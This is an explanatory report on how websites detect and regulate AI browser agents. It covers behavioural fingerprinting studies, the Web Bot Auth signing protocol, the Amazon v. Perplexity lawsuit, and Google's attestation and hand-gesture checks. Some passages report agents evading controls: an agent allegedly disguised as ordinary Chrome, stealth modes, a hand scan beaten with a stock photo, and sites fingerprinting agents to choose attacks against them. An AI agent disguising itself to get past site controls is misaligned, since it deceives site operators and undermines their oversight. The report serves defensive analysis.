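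That person could switch to a less cautious model, however, and the two open models completed 78% and 96% of the phone tasks with no fee per attempt. Hosted safeguards therefore help most against casual abusers and in complicated work where the best models have a clear advantage, and least against the simple, repetitive abuse that makes up much of what websites face. A site usually can't tell which model a visitor is running, so it still has to limit what an agent that never refuses can do.

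## Telling agents from people by behaviour: the FP-Agent study

To apply different rules to agents and people, a site first has to tell them apart. When an agent runs on a customer's own laptop, the IP address and the browser's label don't help. *FP-Agent*, a University of California, Davis study from May 2026, tests whether a visitor's behaviour on the page reveals more. Wang and colleagues compared seven browser agents with 56 undergraduate volunteers.

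### How the study collected its evidence

The researchers built a website purely to record its visitors. Each agent and student volunteer used a separate copy at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each session. Agents and students did the same three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum discussion. Five agents were commercial products, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, and two were open source. Each agent completed 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 between them.

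A script on each page gathered two kinds of fingerprint. For the browser fingerprint, it read properties such as screen resolution and fonts. Many of these are categories rather than numbers, so the researchers gave each possible value its own yes-or-no column, which turned a much shorter list of properties into 418 features.

A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern of typing, scrolling and pointer movement that distinguishes one visitor from another. Browsers already report key presses, pointer movements and text field changes to the page. The study's script recorded the time of each event, and the researchers summarised every session in 50 features, such as the average time between keystrokes and how much that time varied.

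They then trained an XGBoost classifier to label each session as a person or one of the seven agents. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers used 80% of the sessions for training and the other 20% for testing.

### The F1 score and the results

Wang and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

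F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 120 sessions come from one agent, and the classifier labels 100 sessions as that agent's, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90 out of 100, recall is 90 out of 120, and F1 is about 0.82. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A classifier with perfect recall but 10% precision gets an F1 of only 0.18, although the plain average of the two would be 0.55.

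| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

These figures cover all eight groups, including people. The test contained about 1,500 sessions, so the behavioural score amounts to roughly one mistake. The classifier made no mistakes when it used both kinds of evidence.

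### Why behaviour revealed more than the browser

A browser fingerprint mostly describes the computer. Three of the agents produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac because they used much the same browser. The classifier attributed that fingerprint to whichever agent had produced it most often in training, so it misidentified the other two. The errors behind the 0.82 therefore came from confusing agents with one another. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent.

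In that last result, the classifier could separate the students from the local agents partly by differences between their computers, because the students used their own and the agents ran on three machines belonging to the researchers. On a real site, a customer and the customer's agent may use the same laptop. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that people and agents never share a fingerprint.

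Agents behave differently from people because they operate a computer through software rather than by hand. People type in an uneven rhythm, press one key before releasing another, and move the pointer along a curved path. The agents in the study typed and scrolled with much less variation and moved the pointer straight to the target. They weren't built to hide these differences, because their developers designed them to finish tasks, and moving like a person doesn't help with that.

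Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, reached a similar explanation in a different way. They had expected to detect agents by the pauses while the model was processing. But the classifier did not need those pauses, because the automation software that carries out the model's decisions left a clearer trace. This kind of behavioural detection therefore identifies how the software operates the browser, which a developer could change without changing the model.

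### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare fully blocked one, Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably blocked it by name. That method wouldn't work on an agent that didn't identify itself.

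The comparison with Cloudflare favours FP-Agent because its classifier was trained on the same seven agents doing the same three tasks on the same site, whereas Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites the company doesn't run. The free controls are also aimed mainly at crawlers, and the researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid bot detection. Even so, the result shows that a site owner who turns on "Block AI Bots" may still be admitting most browser agents.

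### Other attempts at the same problem

Two studies from June 2026 help show which of these findings depend on the set-up. Fayolle and colleagues examined the browser, the IP address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, but not behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined connection data with behaviour.

| Study | Agents | People | F1 without behaviour | F1 from behaviour alone |
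|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | The researchers, on two computers | 0.93 from the browser, 0.99 with connection data | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 volunteers | 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the data | 1.00 |

Fayolle and colleagues' result of 0.93 suggests that browser fingerprints can be more useful than *FP-Agent* implies, at least for agents that run in a provider's data centre, where the hardware is distinctive and rarely changes. Agents on a user's own machine were harder to recognise. But the human sample came from two of the researchers' computers, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a check would mistake a customer for an agent.

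Both studies that measured behaviour found that it separated agents from people almost perfectly when the classifier was tested on the same agents and site it was trained on. The scores are much lower when either the agents or the site changes.

### New tasks and new agents

Wang and colleagues tested how well the classifier handled an unfamiliar task by training it on two tasks and scoring it on the third. The F1 score from behaviour fell to 0.80 when the held-out task was the forum, 0.74 when it was shopping and 0.63 when it was the flight booking. Filling in a long form involves different typing and scrolling from reading a discussion, and the classifier had partly learned the differences between tasks as well as those between visitors. A site would therefore need to train the classifier on examples from its own pages.

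Adding the browser fingerprint raised the scores back to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the same computers appeared in training and testing, so some of that recovery may have come from recognising the researchers' equipment.

A new agent is harder to identify because FP-Agent must assign it one of eight existing labels, possibly "person". Choudhary and colleagues measured this kind of error with detectors trained only on people and conventional bots. Three of the four detectors misclassified between 30% and 39% of AI agents as people. Adding agents as a third category eliminated the errors, but only because the researchers already had agent sessions to train on.

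In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) removed one of 14 AI models at a time from a classifier's training data and tested whether the classifier could tell that the removed model's sessions came from none of the others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection scores were only somewhat above 0.6 for most models, and below 0.5 for one model on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers call reliable detection of unknown agents an open problem.

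The behaviour of familiar agents also changes. Wang and colleagues saw no continuous pointer movement from any of their seven agents, but Kang and colleagues, who used newer models, recorded it from several. Kang and colleagues' classifier still separated those agents from people, but a site that had relied on the absence of continuous pointer movement would have started to miss them. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent recognises the next.

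None of the agents in *FP-Agent* was deliberately imitating a person, though a fraudster would have good reason to try. Early attempts at disguise often failed. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes some agents offer could make them easier to detect, because a partly altered browser has inconsistent characteristics. But Wang and colleagues say their features may become less reliable as agents imitate people more closely, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify an agent that perfectly mimics a person's behaviour and network traffic. A near-perfect score against ordinary agents is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work against a determined attacker.

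Behavioural evidence also takes time to accumulate. FP-Agent's accuracy levelled off after about three minutes of behaviour, or about one minute when the browser fingerprint was included. That is early enough for a site to act during a long shopping session. But a login form has only two fields, and the fastest agents in *Broken Gates* completed one in under a minute on average, so the site might have to decide whether the visitor was an agent before it had enough evidence.

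### How many customers a small error rate affects

Even a very accurate detector can flag more people than agents if nearly all visitors are people. Choudhary and colleagues found an extreme case while looking for the smallest useful set of features. A classifier using a single feature caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was 33%, since a third of the test sessions came from agents. On a site where agents make up 1% of visits, its precision would be 1%.

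A hypothetical shop gets a million visits a day, 10,000 from agents and 990,000 from people. Its detector catches 99% of the agents, or 9,900. The table shows the results at different false-positive rates (the share of people the detector wrongly classifies as agents).

| False-positive rate | People flagged per day | Share of flagged visits that are agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% |
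| 0.1% | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 99% |

Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from agents. A detector that is right 99% of the time about both agents and people would flag 9,900 of each, so half its flags would be wrong. If the shop blocked every flagged visit, it would turn away 9,900 real customers a day. The share of correct flags rises as agents become more common. If agents made 10% of the visits, the same detector would flag 99,000 agents and 9,000 people, so about 92% of its flags would be correct.

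*FP-Agent* can't show which row of the table applies to a real site, because its test set contained only about 110 human sessions. A detector that makes no mistakes in 110 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, which at the invented shop would mean nearly 27,000 people misclassified a day. The uncertainty is greater still because the sessions came from just 56 students, and the same student may have appeared in both the training and the test data. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 independent human sessions without an error.

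The harm from a false alarm depends on what the site does next. Blocking a real customer loses that customer, while asking for a second factor before a payment delays them by a few seconds. A detector with a 1% error rate could therefore be useful for choosing whom to ask for more proof and still be unacceptable for deciding whom to refuse service.

### People who use assistive technology

False alarms affect some people more than others. As with the trace checks on puzzles, someone who uses a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse may look more like an agent than like a student. A11yBoost's *Are CAPTCHA systems failing accessibility*, a trade article, makes the same criticism of behavioural CAPTCHAs. Password managers fill in a login form at once, so they could cause false alarms for a much larger group.

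An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers use assistive technology, and on any given day the detector flags half of them but nobody else. Its false-positive rate is only 0.5%, but these customers would meet an obstacle on about every second visit. If the detector always reacts to the same habits, some of them would meet one on every visit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behaviour, and they give no separate results for people who use assistive technology. A site would have to test the method with such users before relying on it.

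Removing the visible puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee access. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, a draft from W3C, the web's main standards body, now also covers checks that require no interaction. Unlike someone who fails a puzzle, a customer who fails an invisible behavioural check may not know why their login was refused, so the site needs to offer another way to log in, such as a passkey or a code sent to a phone.

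### What recording behaviour costs in privacy

A site doesn't know in advance which visitors are agents, so it has to record everyone's behaviour. The features in *FP-Agent* summarise rhythm and movement rather than what a person wrote, but a script that records individual keys could also capture passwords, private messages or text the visitor deleted before sending. A careful site would calculate the summaries in the visitor's browser and discard the raw events.

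Summaries can still identify people. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers have long used typing rhythm and mouse movement to recognise individuals, and so often call them behavioural biometrics. Changing a typing rhythm is much harder than deleting a cookie or buying a new computer.

In *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) studied a broader kind of behaviour, the browsing habits of 150,000 users. They found these habits consistent enough to link separate identifiers belonging to the same person, such as those from before and after someone cleared their cookies. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. A single shop sees far less of a person's browsing than the dataset contained, but a security company whose script runs on thousands of sites might see much of it.

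Data collected to stop fraud could also be used for advertising. In *Beyond the Crawl*, Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2025) describe browser fingerprinting as an increasingly common tool for profiling and targeted advertising. Both uses need much the same data, so visitors usually can't tell which one a script is for. Keeping the data only briefly and banning its reuse would limit the harm without making the detector less accurate during the visit.

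Identifying agents by their behaviour can also put their users at risk. When Lugoloobi and colleagues knew which software surrounded the model, they could identify the model from its actions on the page, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. A malicious site could do the same, then choose an attack known to work on that model and make the agent act against its user's interests.

### An agent is not necessarily an abuser

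A correct label identifies the type of visitor but not its intent. The same agent types and scrolls similarly whether its owner is buying a keyboard or trying a stolen password, and *FP-Agent* does not try to distinguish the two. A detector of agents also misses abuse by people, including the paid workers at some CAPTCHA-solving services.

A site still has to judge intent from what the visitor does. The telecom carrier whose agent traffic stood out for its unusually fast browser updates let that traffic continue but kept monitoring it.

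Behavioural detection is most useful for visitors who don't say what they are. An honest agent could make it unnecessary by signing its requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary and several of the agents they tested didn't sign.

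## Agents that identify themselves: Web Bot Auth and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets an automated visitor sign its requests, so a website can check whether the visitor is who it claims to be. The attackers at the marketplace that Cequence studied could use a popular AI agent's name because a user-agent string is only text. They would have needed the agent operator's secret key to forge a signature.

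The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a Web Bot Auth working group. Meunier and Major (2026), engineers at Cloudflare and Google, set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, called for a finished specification by April 2026, but the group adopted their draft only on 1 September, so details could still change.

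### One signed request, step by step

The protocol uses a pair of linked keys, as passkeys do. Suppose a company called Errand runs a shopping agent, and a customer asks the agent to find skis at an online shop.

1. Errand creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its own website, known as a key directory.
2. The agent prepares a request for the shop's ski page. It adds the address of Errand's directory, a list of the parts it is signing, and the signature itself.
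3. The shop fetches the public key from Errand's directory. It can keep a copy, so later requests don't need another fetch.
4. The shop uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent browse freely, limit its requests, ask the customer to confirm a purchase, or turn the agent away.

The signature is the result of a calculation on the private key and a short text:

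signature = sign(private key, signed text)

signed text = shop's domain + directory address + creation time + expiry time + key identifier + protocol label

If anyone changes the signed text or uses a different private key, the check fails. The signature in Meunier and Major's sample request expires 11,111 seconds after it is created, or a little over three hours. They recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

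| What arrives at the shop | Result | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Errand's address, signed with Errand's key | Passes | Someone who holds Errand's key signed it |
| Errand's address, signed with an impostor's key | Fails | It can't credit the request to Errand |
| A new address, signed with the matching new key | Passes | The sender is an agent the shop doesn't know |
| A signature copied from Errand's earlier request to the same shop | Can pass until it expires | Errand's key made the signature, but someone else may have sent the request |
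| No signature | Nothing to check | Nothing about the sender |

A copied signature can be reused for other requests to the same shop because the draft only requires signatures to cover the shop's domain, not the page or the action. A signature made for a price check, for example, would also be valid on a login attempt. An operator can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digest of any submitted data. Encryption normally hides signatures in transit, so copying one would usually require access to a system that handles the traffic.

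Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote to another IETF group that he and a colleague worried the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail verification.

A stolen private key would be worse, since the thief could sign anything. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately, so the operator can only remove it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. The sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief might be able to keep using the key for that long.

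If an agent ran on customers' own computers and every copy contained the same private key, somebody would probably extract it. The operator could instead sign requests on its own servers or give each installation a separate key, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track.

### What a site gains, and who signs

The main benefit of signatures is that a site can give a known agent special treatment without also giving it to impostors using the agent's name. Lists of IP addresses already do this for crawlers in data centres, but companies that rent cloud servers often share addresses with other tenants, and dedicated addresses are expensive. A signature works from any IP address, including a household's. Signatures also let a site count requests per agent operator, however many addresses the operator uses.

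Several large companies had adopted parts of the system by late 2026. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division introduced signing for agents in its hosted browser later that year. Cloudflare publishes software for signing requests and checking signatures. An August 2026 version of the draft by Meunier and Major also lists signing code from the bot-defence firm HUMAN Security and from Stytch, which makes login software, and a module for checking signatures on the widely used Apache web server.

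Most agents apparently don't use Web Bot Auth, even though code for it is available. If Arkose Labs counted every valid signature as a verified identity in its third-quarter figures, at most 2.3% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw were signed.

One reason may be that a signature makes an agent easier to block as well as to allow, so developers who expect sites to block their agents have little reason to sign. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one agent in *FP-Agent*, Manus, probably because it identified itself.

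### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid Web Bot Auth signature shows only that the request was signed with a key published at a certain address, though descriptions of the protocol often credit it with more. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone approved what it is asking for. If the address belongs to a company the shop knows, the shop can reasonably infer who runs the agent, but that knowledge comes from outside the protocol.

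The signature also doesn't identify the customer. If a thief and an honest account holder use the same commercial agent, the shop sees the same operator's signature on both logins. After a theft, the shop could report it to the operator, which can look up the customer responsible and close their account. But to stop the thief during the login, the shop still needs a second factor or a step-up check. Blocking the operator would also block every other customer of that agent.

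Web Bot Auth makes it much harder to impersonate a known agent, but someone testing stolen passwords can still leave out the signature and try to pass as a person, which is no harder than before. Signing is voluntary, and people's ordinary browsers don't sign, so a site can't reject all unsigned requests without rejecting nearly all its human visitors.

### Registries and the advantage of being known

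Anyone with a website can publish a key, and an agent needs no prior arrangement with the sites it visits, so the protocol is as open to a student's project as it is to Google. But an abuser can also publish a key, then switch to a new address once sites start blocking the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A sensible site will therefore be wary of unfamiliar addresses, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage against companies whose agents the site already knows.

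Registries could help newcomers or make the problem worse. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes a format for lists of agents and a "card" on which each operator describes its agent. The lists contain the address of each operator's key directory, not the keys themselves, so sites still get the keys from the operator. A small shop could rely on such a list instead of investigating hundreds of agents, but if most shops relied on the same list, its owner would have a large say in which agents could use the web. Cloudflare is well placed to become that owner because it helped write both drafts, keeps its own directory of bots and sells bot management.

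The working group knows about this risk. An early *DRAFT Charter* ruled out new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers, and the IETF charter commits the group to addressing effects on the web's openness. But Meunier and Major's protocol leaves sites free to treat signed and unsigned requests however they like, so the group can't stop sites from choosing a central gatekeeper, even if the protocol doesn't include one.

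### Why Amazon sued Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser grew out of a dispute about whether an agent acting for a customer must identify itself. Comet includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't want Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

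Amazon also says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of later resuming it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law, the CDAFA. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Everyone agreed that Comet's users had permission to open their own accounts. Amazon argued that a customer can't give Perplexity permission to use Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused it.

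A 2016 precedent, Facebook v. Power Ventures, supported this. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have let that company in. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) discusses the case as background to Amazon's.

Amazon also complained that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers and gave customers a worse shopping experience. Perplexity replied that Amazon mainly wanted to protect its advertising and its own AI tools. On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). It also called Amazon's theory an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at digital breaking and entering (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping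 Fraud Case*).

Both sides' commercial motives are plausible, but neither settles the legal question. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable skis skips the sponsored ones, which costs Amazon money. It also sends screenshots of a logged-in account to a third company, which could worry a shop even if it sold no advertising.

### The rulings

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sued Perplexity |
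| March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet's assistant from Amazon's store |
| March 2026 | The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect |
| 4 August 2026 | A Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the injunction |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's bid to reverse the panel's decision |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon's amended complaint became public |

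A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a court can make before trial if, among other things, the party asking for it is likely to win. Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win, reasoning that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

The appeals panel disagreed about who had accessed the accounts. FindLaw explains that the assistant takes screenshots in the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for that browser to carry out. On the evidence before the panel, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The panel concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person" under the CFAA. If Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't matter whether Amazon had authorised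 it to. The panel distinguished Power Ventures on the same ground.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes a second reason. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that under Amazon's theory, ordinary people could face criminal liability for using an agent. They also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

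The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in the two computer laws and to the evidence about this assistant. The ruling therefore doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites, or to do so without identifying themselves. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a developer could still be liable if its agent had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a site's servers.

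That limit could soon matter a great deal, because agents are moving from customers' computers to their providers' servers, according to JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal. If two agents did the same shopping for the same customer, one on the customer's computer and the other in a data centre, only the second might expose its maker to a hacking claim. This distinction is odd, since the customer's wishes and the effect on the shop are the same in both cases. It might also encourage developers to run agents on customers' computers, where sites find them harder to recognise.

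It is unclear whether the "tool" reasoning would also protect companies that make software for abuse. In McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman discusses the ruling and recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also relayed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster could have pursued only the brokers under the new reasoning, or whether the older case suggests that Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

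The decision does not help a person who logs in through an agent with a stolen password. If the agent's user is the one who accesses the site, the thief is the one who accesses the victim's account.

### Where the dispute stands

The case is back in the trial court, and the amended complaint is the latest reported step as of early December 2026. No court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so Amazon's position would improve if it could show that the panel had those facts wrong.

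Amazon has also come to rely less on hacking law and more on contract law. The panel had noted in a footnote that its decision didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violates the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

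Amazon's complaints about Muse resemble those about Comet. It says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and scrapes account data. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, because they are in secure storage that the agent can use without reading. By blocking Muse, Amazon also showed that it can recognise at least some of the agent's visits, even though it says Muse doesn't identify itself.

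A contract claim brings the customer into the dispute, because the customer accepted the terms. Goldman asks what legal exposure users have if Perplexity is not liable. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but it could warn them or close their accounts, and someone who relies on Amazon might give up the agent rather than risk losing their account.

### Whether a user's software needs permission

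Perplexity's supporters see the case as a threat to the open web. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) backed Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, joined by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief supporting Perplexity. EFF said the August ruling was legally and technically correct because customers, rather than Perplexity, operate the assistant.

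The objection rests on how the web has usually worked. A site sends a page, and the visitor's own software determines how it appears. People use browsers that block advertisements, password managers and screen readers without asking each site first. On this view, a shopping agent is one more such program, and a person who may compare prices and press "buy" may delegate both to software. A shop that could veto the agent could also veto any tool that made its prices easier to compare or its advertising easier to avoid.

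Requiring agents to identify themselves would come close to giving sites a veto over them, because a site can block any agent it can identify. Blocking all agents could hurt people who depend on them, such as someone who can't use a mouse and may find an agent the easiest way to shop. Goldman adds that if sites could use contracts to bar software, people might have to check for permission before visiting each service, or risk getting into serious legal trouble by accident.

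Amazon replies that an agent is more like a business than a browser. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that outside applications that offer to buy from other companies "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

The comparison fits only partly. A delivery app takes the order itself and sends its own courier, while Comet's user buys from Amazon directly, through an existing account. But Perplexity's servers receive images of the account and determine the next click, so a mistake or security failure there could affect thousands of Amazon customers at once. Amazon might then have to handle the complaints and refunds, which gives it a legitimate interest in knowing which agent placed an order.

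Sites also need some power to exclude visitors. Goldman accepts that server operators must be able to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need if the law backs every refusal. A shop can cite the same clause in its terms to ban an agent for testing stolen passwords or for ignoring sponsored products.

A law could require commercial agents to identify themselves and still limit a shop's freedom to refuse them, much as a shop can ask for a customer's name but can't turn the customer away for any reason it likes. Web Bot Auth could provide the identification, but no current rule protects agents from refusal. Without that protection, a developer in Perplexity's position who signed its agent's requests would mainly be making them easier to block for a company that wants to do so.

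## Google's checks for a trusted device or a living person

Web Bot Auth helps a site only with agents whose makers choose to sign their requests. For other suspicious visitors, Google is testing checks that require something an agent on a rented server doesn't have, such as an approved phone or a human hand. Both checks come from reCAPTCHA, which Google made part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, on 22 April 2026.

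Google announced the change in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026). Existing reCAPTCHA customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically, at the same price and without changing anything on their sites. Google Cloud lists credential stuffing, account takeover and automated account creation among the abuses the product detects. Sites also get a dashboard of agent traffic, which draws on Web Bot Auth and other methods, and a policy engine for setting rules on whom to allow, block or challenge.

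Zhen credits the product with an average 51% reduction in account takeovers but gives no sample size or time period. The figure is probably weak evidence about the new checks, since Google published it three months before the phone check appeared in its release notes.

### What is live and what is on trial

Google labels a feature "Preview" when customers can try it before its general release. The table is based on Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* up to 1 September 2026 and its help pages.

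| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Existing reCAPTCHA checks | Live, and unchanged by the move to Fraud Defense |
| Dashboard of agent traffic | Live since 29 July |
| Policy engine | Preview since 24 July |
| Phone check with a QR code | Preview since 24 July; Google also calls it "experimental" |
| Hand-gesture check | A test; absent from the release notes and from the list of challenges a site can add |

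In the phone check, the visitor scans a QR code on the computer screen with a phone. The phone then runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that ordinary apps can't read or alter. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's background software, while an iPhone can use a small temporary app. A visitor browsing on a phone presses a button instead.

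Google Cloud calls this check "AI-resistant" and says moving the verification to a second device makes large-scale attacks harder. Zhen says Google designed it to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Neither source gives test results. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, found an archived help page from October 2025 that already set a minimum version of Play Services, so the work began well before the announcement.

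### Device attestation, step by step

Google's help pages don't explain exactly what the phone sends. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, an article for EFF, identifies the method as device attestation, in which hardware vouches for the device it belongs to. It generally works like this:

1. The manufacturer or Google places a private key in protected hardware. Apps can request a signature made with the key but can't copy the key itself.
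2. The site, or a company acting for it, sends the device a random number.
3. The protected hardware writes a statement containing that number and facts about the device, then signs it.
4. The site checks that the signature leads back to a manufacturer it trusts and that the number is the one it sent, which stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
5. The site decides whether a device in that condition is good enough.

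Android apps already use Google's Play Integrity API to check the phone they run on. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a phone running Android 13 or later counts as genuine only if it runs a manufacturer's certified version of Android. Its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, must also be locked, which makes it hard to substitute another system.

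A valid statement therefore shows that a genuine device in an approved state took part, but not that a person was holding it. Sun and colleagues had AI agents tap and type on a physical phone, which could still be genuine and certified. Attestation also doesn't show that the user is honest, since a fraudster can own an ordinary phone. A paid worker could also scan codes for somebody else, much as workers at solving services complete puzzles. Google's instructions don't mention any check that the phone and the computer are in the same place.

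Whether the phone check makes bulk abuse expensive depends on whether the site limits how many sign-ups each phone can approve. If each scan takes 15 seconds, one phone could approve 10,000 sign-ups in about 42 hours. If the site allowed each phone ten sign-ups in total, a fraudster would need 1,000 phones, which would cost $50,000 at an illustrative $50 each. The attestation makes such a limit possible, but only if the site can tell that two statements came from the same phone.

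### The hand-gesture test

The other check is for a living person. Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification* explains that the visitor turns on a camera and performs one or more gestures. Google's software then extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand and uses them to assess whether the hand is real.

James (2026), in *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*, reported in July that testers had beaten the hand scan with a stock photo. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, traces the result to an X user and a journalist at the news site Neowin. The X user replaced the webcam's video with a stock photo of a hand, and the check accepted it. The journalist then did the same after a few tries with different photos.

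Two successes against an experimental check are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Google may since have improved it. But a still photograph is about the easiest way to imitate a moving hand, and AI can now generate convincing video. The underlying problem is that the site can't easily tell whether the video sent by a visitor's computer came from a camera, and better gesture recognition wouldn't solve that. Attestation could help by having the camera's hardware sign the video, but that would bring back the need for approved devices.

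### Anonymous tokens

A company that counts sign-ups per phone has to recognise each phone, and if it does this on many sites, it can track the phone's owner across them. Anonymous tokens can enforce a limit on sign-ups per phone without this tracking. The best-known system is Privacy Pass, and the IETF published its current version as a standard in 2024. Apple uses it so that owners of its devices see fewer CAPTCHAs. GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, says Google plans to use Privacy Pass for reCAPTCHA on Apple hardware.

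The phone first proves to a checking service, for example by attestation, that it qualifies. An issuer then signs a token without seeing it. The phone gives the token to a site, which checks the signature and refuses any token it has already accepted. The method that lets the issuer sign something it can't see is called a blind signature. In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The phone picks a token number m and a random number r to hide it:

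hidden token = m × r^e mod n

issuer's reply = (hidden token)^d mod n = m^d × r mod n

final signature = reply ÷ r = m^d mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The issuer chose the three numbers so that raising r to the power e and then to the power d gives back r, which the phone can then divide out.

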